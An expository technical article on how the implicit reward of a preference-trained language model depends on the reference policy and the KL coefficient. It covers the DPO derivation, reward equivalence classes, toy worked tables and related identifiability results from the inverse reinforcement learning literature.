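# How a language model's implicit reward depends on the reference policy and the KL coefficient

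## The implicit reward, the reference policy and the KL coefficient

A language model's implicit reward is a score for responses that an analyst computes from the model's own probabilities. For a prompt x and a response y, the analyst divides the probability that the model assigns to y by the probability that a second model, the reference policy, assigns to y. The analyst then takes the logarithm of this ratio and multiplies it by a positive number β, the KL coefficient. The reference policy is usually an earlier version of the model under study. Both the reference policy and β come from a common training method in which the developer rewards the model for good responses and penalises it for drifting away from the reference. In this method, the reward determines which model is best, and an analyst can reverse the algebra to find a reward for which a finished model is the best.

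Inferring a reward from a model appeals to people who want to know what objective the model's behaviour serves, since they can compute its probabilities but cannot look up its objective. However, the finished model includes neither the reference policy nor the KL coefficient β. The analyst has to supply both, and different choices give different rewards for the same model.

### Policies, log-probabilities and KL divergence

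A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities, each of which depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + log π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) + …

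In practice, the calculations use this sum, as Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It can be a large negative number even for ordinary text. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −139.

A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses for each prompt is called a policy, written π. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where Lambert's glossary *Definitions* describes a policy as the rule an agent follows to choose an action in a given state. Here the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action.

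The usual measure of how far one policy lies from another is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence of π from π_ref is the average of the log ratio log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, because it weights each response by its probability under π. Responses that π almost never produces therefore contribute little, however common they are under π_ref.

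### The stages of training

Developers build a policy in stages. They first pretrain a base model on a very large body of text, which Lambert credits with giving the model its world knowledge, fluency and broad capabilities. The base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on good example responses, producing the SFT model. In preference training, the developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, records which one a human or an automated judge prefers, and adjusts the policy accordingly. Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker scores the response, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution.

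The classic form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard pipeline. The developer samples pairs of responses from the SFT model, has people choose between them, and fits a reward model to these choices. The reward model is a separate network that assigns each response a number r(x, y). Reinforcement learning then tunes the policy to produce responses with high rewards while keeping it close to the SFT model.

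### The objective and its optimum

In symbols, the last step of RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where the expectation E runs over prompts from the training set and responses drawn from π. The reference policy π_ref is the SFT model in the standard pipeline, and training also starts from it. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying that price. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it has seen, so a policy that wanders far off can collect high scores that mean nothing. And without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

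This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL divergence puts both terms under one average, so that for each prompt the task is to maximise the mean of r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the mean of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. Now define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

a sum over all possible responses, which depends on the prompt, the reward, the reference and β, but not on π. With its help one can form a new distribution:

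π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first is smallest, at zero, only when π equals π_r, so the optimal policy is π_r. It is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and points out that a response with probability zero under the reference keeps probability zero, whatever its reward. Zhao adds that language models seldom give a token a probability of exactly zero, but the probability of a long sequence can be extremely small.

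Taking logarithms and solving for the reward inverts the formula:

r(x, y) = β · log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to a given prompt.

The table below works through both directions for a toy case with three possible responses and β = 1. The reference probabilities and rewards are arbitrary, and the last two columns follow from the formulas, with Z = 2.15 and log Z = 0.77.

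| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

The implicit reward equals the original reward minus 0.77 for every response. It ranks the responses differently from the policy's probabilities. C has the highest reward, but the optimal policy produces B most often because the reference policy gives C a third of B's probability.

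### From preferences to direct preference optimization

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. For a long time this limited the use of the inverted formula. Rafailov and colleagues removed the obstacle by combining it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choices between pairs that dates from 1952. Under Bradley-Terry the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

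P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal rewards are each chosen with probability one half, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen with probability about 0.73. The model assumes that the choices depend on a single number for each response. Zhao treats it as a local approximation to a messier process, in which fatigue, ambiguous instructions and disagreement about values also affect the labels.

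When one substitutes the inverted formula for both rewards, the term β·log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can report. It is convenient to write it with margins. The margin of a distribution q for two responses is log q(y₁|x) − log q(y₂|x), positive when q favours y₁ and negative when it favours y₂. Then

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β · ( margin of π_r − margin of π_ref )

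In the toy case, the optimal policy's margin for C over B is −0.10 and the reference's margin is −1.10. The difference is 1.00, which is exactly the gap between the two rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap gives a 73 per cent chance that a rater prefers C. Although the optimal policy produces C slightly less often than B, it encodes a clear preference for C relative to the reference.

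Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the training method that follows. It drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and fits the policy to the recorded choices directly. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β·log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β·log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

averaged over the data. This is the ordinary loss for fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model, with the implicit reward in the reward model's place. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it does so more strongly where the implicit reward still orders the pair wrongly. Hence the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Lambert considers this the point that people most often miss about DPO: it does fit a reward model, and the policy is that reward model. The original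 code even returns the implicit rewards of both responses alongside the loss.

The loss depends only on differences between responses, so it only loosely determines their absolute probabilities. Lambert describes how DPO can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, as long as the rejected one falls further. A response that raters liked can therefore have a negative implicit reward, and that reward is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

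### Equivalent rewards and Theorem 1

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, that is, if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x) for some function f. For example, adding five points to the reward for every answer to one question and subtracting two from the reward for every answer to another gives an equivalent reward.

Equivalent rewards, which differ only by a shift f(x), induce the same preference probabilities (Lemma 1), because the shift cancels in every difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. They also have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective (Lemma 2). The shift multiplies every term π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) by exp(f(x)/β), and this factor cancels because Z(x) contains it too. Preference data therefore cannot identify a particular member of a class, and the choice of member does not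 matter for training a policy.

Theorem 1 connects the classes to policies. Take a reference policy that gives every response a positive probability, and take a β greater than zero. Then every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π. The proof is constructive. Start from any reward r in the class and subtract the prompt-dependent term:

f(r; π_ref, β)(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log Σ_y′ π_ref(y′|x) · exp( r(x, y′)/β )

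The sum is Z(x), so by the inverted formula the result equals β·log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The operator f maps the toy case's rewards of 0, 1 and 2 to −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, and it maps rewards of 5, 6 and 7 to the same three numbers.

By a further proposition, each class contains only one reward of this form. Suppose two such rewards, for policies π and π′, differed by f(x). Then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x)·exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Both policies sum to one over all responses, so the factor must be 1 and f(x) must be zero. DPO therefore loses no generality by working with log ratios.

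The theorem's opening condition matters most for interpreting a finished model. It fixes the reference policy and the coefficient β, both arguments of f(r; π_ref, β), and the one-to-one match between policies and classes of rewards holds for that pair. A different pair gives a different but equally exact match. Changing the reference generally assigns the same policy to a different class, and changing β scales every difference between rewards.

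An analyst cannot detect a wrong choice of reference policy by checking that the model is optimal for its implicit reward. If we substitute the implicit reward β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) into the formula for the optimal policy, the reference cancels, Z(x) equals 1, and the formula returns π. Every language model is therefore the exact optimum of its implicit reward against any reference with positive probabilities, including one that was not used in training.

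### Two blanks in the formula

The developer chooses the reference policy and β before DPO training starts. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts. Their reference was the SFT model where one existed. They had no SFT model for their dialogue experiment, so they made a reference by fine-tuning a base model on the preferred answers alone. They present this as a way to reduce the mismatch with the true reference distribution, the unknown model that had written the responses in the data set. The reference policy in the original experiments could therefore differ from the model that generated the responses being compared.

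Current models leave more checkpoints that could serve as the reference policy. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for the model family of the same name, describes midtraining and a long-context extension between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how later training changes models, lists the checkpoints that several open developers have released. OLMo 2 7B went from base model to SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. One branch of OLMo 3 7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so it has no SFT model.

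Both the coefficients and the checkpoints vary. The settings in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of OLMo 2, include a DPO stage that starts from the SFT model with β = 5 on length-normalised log-probabilities, followed by reinforcement learning that starts from the DPO model with a KL coefficient of 0.01. Someone who receives only the last checkpoint can compute π(y|x) for any response, but can't tell from it which reference policy and β to use in the implicit reward formula.

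## What changes in the reward when the reference changes

Suppose that two analysts examine the same finished model with the same β, but one uses a reference ρ and the other a different reference ρ′. Their implicit rewards are

r_ρ(x, y) = β·log( π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) ) and r_ρ′(x, y) = β·log( π(y|x)/ρ′(y|x) )

When we subtract one from the other, log π cancels. This gives the change-of-reference formula:

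r_ρ′(x, y) = r_ρ(x, y) + β·log( ρ(y|x)/ρ′(y|x) )

Replacing ρ by ρ′ raises the reward of every response that is less likely under ρ′ than under ρ, and lowers the reward of every response that is more likely. This change does not depend on π, so anyone who has both references can compute it without access to the model under study.

Two different references never give equivalent rewards. For the rewards to be equivalent, the added term would have to be the same for every response to a given prompt. Then ρ(y|x) would equal ρ′(y|x) times a factor that depends only on the prompt. Since both distributions sum to one, that factor would be 1, and the references would be identical.

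The same algebra is older than language models. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, assumes that all actions are equally likely before the reward comes into play. He adds that this costs no generality, because the reward can absorb any other starting distribution. For a language model, the objective E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ ρ) is equal to

E[ r(x, y) + β·log ρ(y|x) ] + β·H(π)

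where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, the mean of −log π(y|x). This version has no reference, but its reward contains the extra term β·log ρ. Both versions give every policy the same value, so they have the same optimum. Someone who designs a reward can move the reference into it for convenience and still know what they moved. An analyst who sees only the optimum can work out the sum r + β·log ρ, up to a function of the prompt, but cannot tell how much of it belongs to r.

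The average reward also changes. Over responses drawn from π, the mean of β·log(π/ρ) is by definition β·KL(π ‖ ρ). Moving from ρ to ρ′ therefore changes the model's mean implicit reward by

β·[ KL(π ‖ ρ′) − KL(π ‖ ρ) ]

The mean implicit reward thus measures the model's distance from the reference and is never negative. If a model's mean reward is higher against its base model than against its SFT model, the model is further from the base model in KL divergence, but this doesn't mean it is better at pursuing any goal.

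### When two responses change places

For many purposes, the order in which the reward ranks two responses matters more than its size. The gap between the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ is β times the amount by which the policy's margin exceeds the reference's, so y₁ ranks above y₂ exactly when the policy's margin is larger. Replacing ρ with ρ′ therefore reverses the order of a pair exactly when the policy's margin lies strictly between the margins of the two references (the flip rule). The coefficient β doesn't affect the order, because multiplying the gap by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

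A small example shows how much the order of responses can change with the reference. Suppose that a prompt allows three responses: a direct answer (A), a hedged answer (B) and a refusal (C). The table gives made-up probabilities for a final model, its SFT model and its base model. It also gives the log ratios of the final model to the SFT model, the base model and a uniform reference that assigns each response a probability of one third. A uniform reference is well defined for these three responses, but would be ambiguous for texts of varying length. With β = 1, the log ratios are the implicit rewards.

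| | Final model | SFT model | Base model | Reward, uniform reference | Reward, SFT reference | Reward, base reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.41 | −0.18 | 0.22 |
| B, hedged answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.11 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| C, refusal | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.51 | 0.69 | −0.92 |
| Order | | | | A, B, C | C, B, A | B, A, C |
| Mean under the final model | | | | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

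The uniform reference and the SFT model give opposite orders, and the base model gives a third. The change-of-reference formula accounts for every entry. Moving from the SFT model to the base model adds log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to A, log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 to B and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 to C, which moves C, the refusal, from first to last.

The margins show which pairs change places.

| Pair | Final model | Uniform | SFT model | Base model |
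|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.51 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| A over C | 0.92 | 0 | 1.79 | −0.22 |
| B over C | 0.41 | 0 | 1.10 | −1.61 |

For A over C, the final model's margin of 0.92 lies between the base model's −0.22 and the SFT model's 1.79, so switching the reference from one to the other reverses which answer gets the higher reward. The same holds for B over C. For A over B, the final model's margin of 0.51 is below both the SFT model's 0.69 and the base model's 1.39, so the hedged answer (B) gets a higher reward than the direct answer (A) with either reference. Switching from the uniform reference to the SFT model reverses all three pairs.

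An analyst who uses the base model as the reference sees refusals fall from 50 to 20 per cent and infers a reward that discourages refusing. If the reference is the SFT model instead, refusals rise from 10 to 20 per cent and the inferred reward encourages them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater with the base-model reward would prefer the refusal to the direct answer 24 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for a rater with the SFT-based reward. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, and the final model's behaviour is the same in both cases.

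### Order changes in trained models

Preference training itself produces flips of this kind. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, work out what a perfectly trained policy would do with a pair of responses. Let α be the share of raters who prefer y₁ to y₂. If the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the trained policy satisfies

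margin of π = margin of π_ref + (1/β)·log( α/(1 − α) )

With β = 0.1 and 60 per cent of raters preferring y₁, the last term is about 4. If the reference favours y₂ by 10, the trained policy still favours y₂ by about 6. As in the earlier toy case with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the implicit reward against the training reference disagrees with the policy's probabilities, ranking y₁ first although y₂ is more probable. A uniform reference has a margin of zero for every pair, so computing the reward against it ranks responses by their probability under the policy, which here reverses the raters' preference for y₁.

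Chen, Malladi and colleagues therefore distinguish reward accuracy, the share of pairs that the implicit reward orders as the raters did, from ranking accuracy, the share that the policy's own probabilities order as the raters did. They consider ranking accuracy more useful in practice because people sample responses from the policy, not from the ratio of policy to reference probabilities. That is a sound reason to prefer it for predicting outputs, but it does not make the policy's probabilities a better guide to the raters' preferences, and in the case just described they are a worse one.

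Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO and tested them on held-out pairs of responses that GPT-4 had scored. They ordered each pair by the implicit reward, with the SFT model as the reference, and by the trained model's probabilities alone, which is equivalent to using a reference that weights all responses equally. With β = 0.1, the model based on Mistral ordered 71.8 per cent of pairs correctly by implicit reward and 49.5 per cent by probabilities alone, so at least 22 per cent of pairs must change order between the two references. For the model based on Tulu 2, the figures were 77.3 and 46.2 per cent, so at least 31 per cent must change order. The true shares may be higher, because changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong partly cancel out in these differences.

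The SFT models had ranking accuracies of only 43.5 and 43.9 per cent, and DPO moved many margins towards the better response but not enough to make them positive. Cho, who worked on the study with Chen and Malladi, describes this mechanism in the blog post *Continued musing on DPO*, writing that the reference's log ratio sets a margin the policy has to beat. If the reference ranks a pair wrongly, the policy need only be slightly less wrong, but if the reference ranks it correctly, the policy has to favour the better response by more than the reference does.

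Cho also points out that two references can rank responses identically but have different margins between them. Raising all of a reference's probabilities to a power and renormalising keeps their order but multiplies every margin by that power. If a reference has a margin of 0.2 for some pair, its third power has a margin of 0.6. For a policy with a margin of 0.5, the implicit reward is higher for the first response under the original reference and higher for the second under the sharpened one. An analyst therefore cannot treat two references as interchangeable just because they give the same ranking.

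### Every reward fits some reference

In the example, three references produced three of the six possible orders. With a free choice of reference, an analyst can produce any order, and in fact any reward. Take a policy π that gives every response a positive probability, any reward r and any β greater than zero. Then define the reference

ρ_r(y|x) = π(y|x)·exp( −r(x, y)/β ) / N(x), with N(x) = Σ_y π(y|x)·exp( −r(x, y)/β )

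This is the policy with the effect of the reward removed, because it scales down the responses that r favours and scales up the others. The implicit reward of π against it is

β·log( π(y|x)/ρ_r(y|x) ) = r(x, y) + β·log N(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so the implicit reward is equivalent to r. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy, and π is always optimal for its own implicit reward. Therefore, π is the optimal policy for r under a KL penalty towards ρ_r.

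The table applies the construction to the final model from the example, again with β = 1.

| Reward for A, B, C | Reference that makes the final model optimal |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 2 | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 |
| −1, 0, −2 | 0.43, 0.10, 0.47 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |

The top two rows contain a reward and its negative. Neither needs an unusual reference, and the one for −1, 0, −2 is close to the base model in the example. In the bottom row, the reward is zero for everything and the reference is the final model itself. When the reward is zero everywhere, the optimal policy is the reference, because any departure from it incurs a KL penalty. Every language model can therefore be interpreted as optimizing a reward of zero, with itself as the reference.

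The construction assumes that N(x) is finite. This always holds for a bounded reward, because N(x) is then an average of bounded numbers. With an unbounded reward, N(x) can be infinite. For example, if r subtracts a fixed amount c for every token and length has no limit, exp(−r/β) grows exponentially with length, and the sum converges only if the probability of long responses under π falls fast enough. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) lists the conditions for the match between policies and rewards: the distributions give positive probability to the same responses, the normalising sum is finite, and the expectations and divergences in the objective are finite. If the model has a maximum response length and the reward is finite, the sums have finitely many terms, so only the condition on positive probabilities remains.

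Together with the earlier result that different references never give equivalent rewards, the proof gives a counterpart to Theorem 1. Rafailov and colleagues held the reference and β fixed and matched each policy with one class of equivalent rewards. If we instead hold the policy and β fixed, each reference matches one class, and every class has a matching reference as long as the sums are finite. For someone who knows only the policy, choosing a reference amounts to choosing the reward. Querying the model on more prompts does not narrow the choice, because the construction works for each prompt separately.

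The result identifies rewards for which the policy is optimal after the fact, but it does not imply that training pursued all of them. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* makes a similar distinction for a model in the middle of training. The model's implicit reward changes with every update, so the current policy being optimal for the current implicit reward does not show that training maximises a fixed score.

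Researchers who infer rewards from demonstrations in robot control face the same ambiguity. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recovered rewards from identical expert demonstrations under two references. One was uniform over the allowed actions, and the other was a bell-shaped distribution from a network that they initialised and then froze. On three simulated bodies, the uniform reference led to higher returns on Swimmer (285 against 208) and Walker2d (4,933 against 4,722), and the bell-shaped one led to higher returns on Hopper (3,868 against 3,414). Returns measure how well the method performs the task, so they are only indirect evidence about the rewards. The experts came from soft actor-critic, a training method that rewards entropy and so corresponds to a uniform reference. The bell-shaped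 reference still did better on Hopper, which suggests that task performance is a poor test of which reference is correct. The researchers conclude, in agreement with the proof, that demonstrations do not separate an unknown reference from the reward without further assumptions.

### Prior, evidence and posterior

The formula for the optimal policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalises to get a posterior. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior, the reward as the source of evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior.

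Korbak and colleagues' derivation introduces an event, such as "this text is inoffensive", and sets its probability for a given text to exp(r). The posterior is then the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward must never be positive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that any bounded reward can be shifted below zero without changing the optimal policy. Korbak and colleagues set β to 1, while *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof with β left in, so that r/β becomes the log-likelihood. The coefficient then determines the strength of the evidence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong KL penalty corresponds to a modest update of the pretrained model, and a weak penalty corresponds to an update on nearly certain evidence.

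In these terms, an analyst who has only the finished model knows the posterior and wants the evidence. A doctor might similarly tell a colleague that a patient has a 20 per cent chance of some disease, without giving the test result or the chance before the test. The result was evidence for the disease if the earlier chance was 10 per cent, but evidence against it if the earlier chance was 50 per cent. The refusal in the three-response example has the same numbers. The evidence favours the refusal over the direct answer by 2.4 to 1 if the prior is the SFT model, but favours the direct answer by about 3.1 to 1 if the prior is the base model.

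Korbak and colleagues wanted instead to explain why the KL penalty is there at all. Without it, the policy would collapse onto a single answer even with a perfect reward, whereas the Bayesian posterior keeps the variety of the prior, which is the reference policy. If they are right, the reward was never a complete description of what training aims at, because the target is a distribution specified by the prior and the evidence (the reward) together. This makes a reward without its reference harder to interpret as "the model's objective", though someone who lacks the prior can't recover it by describing the problem in Bayesian terms.

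Their account also separates the choice of a target distribution from the work of approximating it, and that separation exposes another source of error. Let π_r be the target for a training reward r, and let π be the policy that training actually reached. Even with the correct reference, the implicit reward of π is

r(x, y) + β·log( π(y|x)/π_r(y|x) ) + a term that depends on the prompt alone

The middle term is the training error, which the formula includes in the reward. Such errors can be large. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that the ranking accuracies of four preference-tuned models were 19 to 59 percentage points below what perfect training would have achieved.

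### Rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a related result about people. They imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer what the person values. The person may not be rational, so the observer must also infer a planner, a function from rewards to policies. A planner and a reward are compatible with the person's behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour when given the reward.

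Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy and every reward there is a compatible planner. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward is. They call this planner indifferent, and it is compatible even with a reward of zero. A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward is also compatible if the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. If the sign of that reward is reversed, a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward is compatible too.

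A reference and a value of β together define a planner, because they turn any reward into an optimal policy. Using the finished model as its own reference corresponds to the indifferent planner with zero reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity also applies here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces both, and they show that degenerate pairs such as this one come close to the minimum. Any compatible pair contains enough information to compute the policy, and the degenerate pairs contain little else. For a language model, "the reference is the model and the reward is zero" is likewise about as short as a complete description can be. If we preferred the simplest explanation, we would therefore favour the reading in which the model has no objective.

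The parallel is incomplete because KL-regularised planners form a much narrower family. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any function from rewards to policies, including functions that ignore the reward or minimise it. With a fixed reference and β, raising a response's reward always raises its probability relative to the others, and the policy determines the reward up to a function of the prompt. Armstrong and Mindermann can explain the same policy with the opposite reward by turning a maximising planner into a minimising one, whereas a KL-regularised planner needs a different reference, proportional to π²/ρ. Their theorem also assumes deterministic policies and rewards between −1 and 1, so it does not directly cover a model that assigns probabilities to all responses, and the result for references needs its own proof.

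The missing information is also of a different kind. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that behaviour has to be supplemented by "normative assumptions", judgements about what counts as reasonable planning or a plausible reward, because no further observation of behaviour can replace them. A person's planner can't be looked up, but the reference policy from a model's training is usually a stored checkpoint, and the developer may still have the file and the value of β. Those records would show which reference was used in training, though which one should define the implicit reward is still open to argument.

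## What the KL coefficient changes and what it leaves alone

The records of a training run may include the training coefficient, the value of β that set how strongly the policy was penalized for moving away from the reference. An analyst who later computes β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) must also choose a value for β, the reading coefficient, which need not equal the training coefficient. Changing the reading coefficient only rescales the finished policy's implicit reward, whereas training with a different coefficient would have produced a different model.

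### Rescaling the reward of a finished model

Doubling the reading coefficient, β in the formula, doubles every implicit reward. Changing β doesn't change the order of responses, so an analyst can set it to 1 when checking which of two answers has the higher reward.

The size of β matters when the reward is used in a formula whose result depends on the reward's scale, such as the Bradley-Terry formula. There, as Zhao puts it, β converts log-ratio margins into preference logits, the numbers that go into σ. In the three-response example with the SFT reference, β was 1, and a rater with the implicit reward chose the refusal over the direct answer 71 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1 the figure is 52 per cent, and with β = 5 it is 99 per cent. The same two models can therefore imply a rater who is nearly indifferent or nearly certain, depending on β. The right β could be determined from records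 of real choices, but not from the policy's probabilities.

The value of β also matters when the implicit reward is added to another reward, because it can change how the sum ranks responses even though it doesn't change how the implicit reward alone ranks them. Suppose a developer wants to discourage refusals and adds 0.5 to the implicit reward of every direct answer. With β = 1, the refusal still scores higher, 0.69 to 0.32. With β = 0.1, the direct answer scores higher, 0.48 to 0.07.

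A developer might also train a new model on the implicit reward. *RLVF* (2024), a study of training on verbal feedback, derives the optimum when the reward is the log ratio of two policies and the second policy is the reference. The optimum is the first policy if the coefficient is 1, and it exaggerates the difference between the two policies if the coefficient is smaller. More generally, computing the reward with coefficient b and training on it with coefficient b′ gives a policy proportional to π_ref·(π/π_ref)^(b/b′). In the three-response example, computing the reward at 1 and training at 0.5 raises the share of refusals from 20 to 36 per cent, and training at 0.25 raises it to 73 per cent.

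Analysts need to be most careful about β when they compare models. Suppose two developers start from the same SFT model and use the same reward, one with β = 0.1 and the other with β = 0.01, and both reach the optimum. The gaps between log ratios will be ten times as large in the second model. An analyst who computes both implicit rewards with β = 1 will conclude that the second model's preferences are ten times as strong, even though using each model's own training coefficient would give equivalent rewards.

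### The policy determines only r/β

Multiply the reward and the KL coefficient by the same positive number c. The training objective becomes

c·E[ r(x, y) ] − c·β·KL( π ‖ π_ref )

which is c times the original objective, so the same policy maximises it. The pairs (r, β) and (c·r, c·β) therefore have the same optimum. The formula for the optimal policy leads to the same conclusion, because the reward and β appear in it only as the ratio r/β.

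A policy and its reference therefore determine only r/β, up to a function of the prompt. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1 lead to the same model as rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 with β = 0.1. Nobody can tell from the finished model whether the developer used large rewards with a large KL penalty or small rewards with a small one.

For a model trained on preferences, even the recorded coefficient leaves some of this ambiguity in place. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, lets the raters' choices have a noise scale s, so that

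P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/s )

If we keep the raters' noise scale s in the derivation of DPO, the β in the loss is the KL coefficient divided by s. The usual presentation sets s to 1. A recorded β of 0.1 could therefore mean a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a noise scale of 1, or a KL coefficient of 1, a noise scale of 10 and rewards ten times as large. Both fit the preference data equally well. The reward computed with DPO's β is therefore in units of the raters' noise. We can use it to compute preference probabilities, but we can't add it to a score in some other unit.

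### How a small training coefficient makes the reference fade

Written in terms of the reward gap, the earlier formula for the margin of a perfectly trained policy is

margin of π = margin of π_ref + Δr/β, with Δr = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The reference's contribution is fixed, while the reward's contribution grows as β shrinks. For example, the reward may slightly favour y₁, with Δr = 0.1, while the reference favours y₂, with a margin of −2.

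| Training coefficient β | Δr/β | Policy margin | Share of y₁ when the policy produces one of the two | β × policy margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −1.9 | 13% | −1.90 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −1 | 27% | −0.10 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 8 | 99.97% | 0.08 |

At β = 0.1, the policy is still more likely to produce the response with the lower reward. At β = 0.01, it almost never produces that response, and the reference has hardly any effect. The last column shows the reward gap computed from the policy alone, without subtracting the reference's margin. It differs from the true gap of 0.1 by β times that margin, so the error is 0.2 at β = 0.1 and 0.02 at β = 0.01. A model trained with a small coefficient is therefore easier to interpret when the reference is unknown, at least for pairs with clearly different rewards.

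Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the optimal policy fails to prefer the better response whenever the reference's margin is at or below −Δr/β. In the table, this happens at every β of 0.05 or more. They also argue that DPO and RLHF then optimise different objectives, but the algebra does not support this stronger claim. The substitution behind DPO holds whether the policy's margin is positive or negative. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough comparisons, both methods have the same optimum, even when that optimum fails to prefer the better response.

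When two answers have equal rewards, Δr/β is zero however small β is, so the optimal policy keeps the reference's margin between them exactly. For example, if an automatic checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every other, the optimal policy for a very small β is close to the reference restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

Real training may miss this target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network that cannot represent the restricted distribution exactly. When β is small, any increase in the share of correct answers outweighs closeness to the base model, so training tends to concentrate on one or a few correct answers. This prediction is qualitative and includes no threshold for β. If such a collapse occurs, the log ratio will show large reward gaps between correct answers that the checker scored equally, even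 when it is computed with the right reference.

### The coefficient in trained models

The accuracies at β = 0.1 used above to count order changes come from an early controlled study of these effects by Liu and colleagues. They started from two SFT models, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, built on Llama 2 7B. They trained both with DPO for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 instructions with pairs of model-written responses. In each pair, the preferred response was the one GPT-4 scored highest out of four, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other three. Liu and colleagues varied β and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

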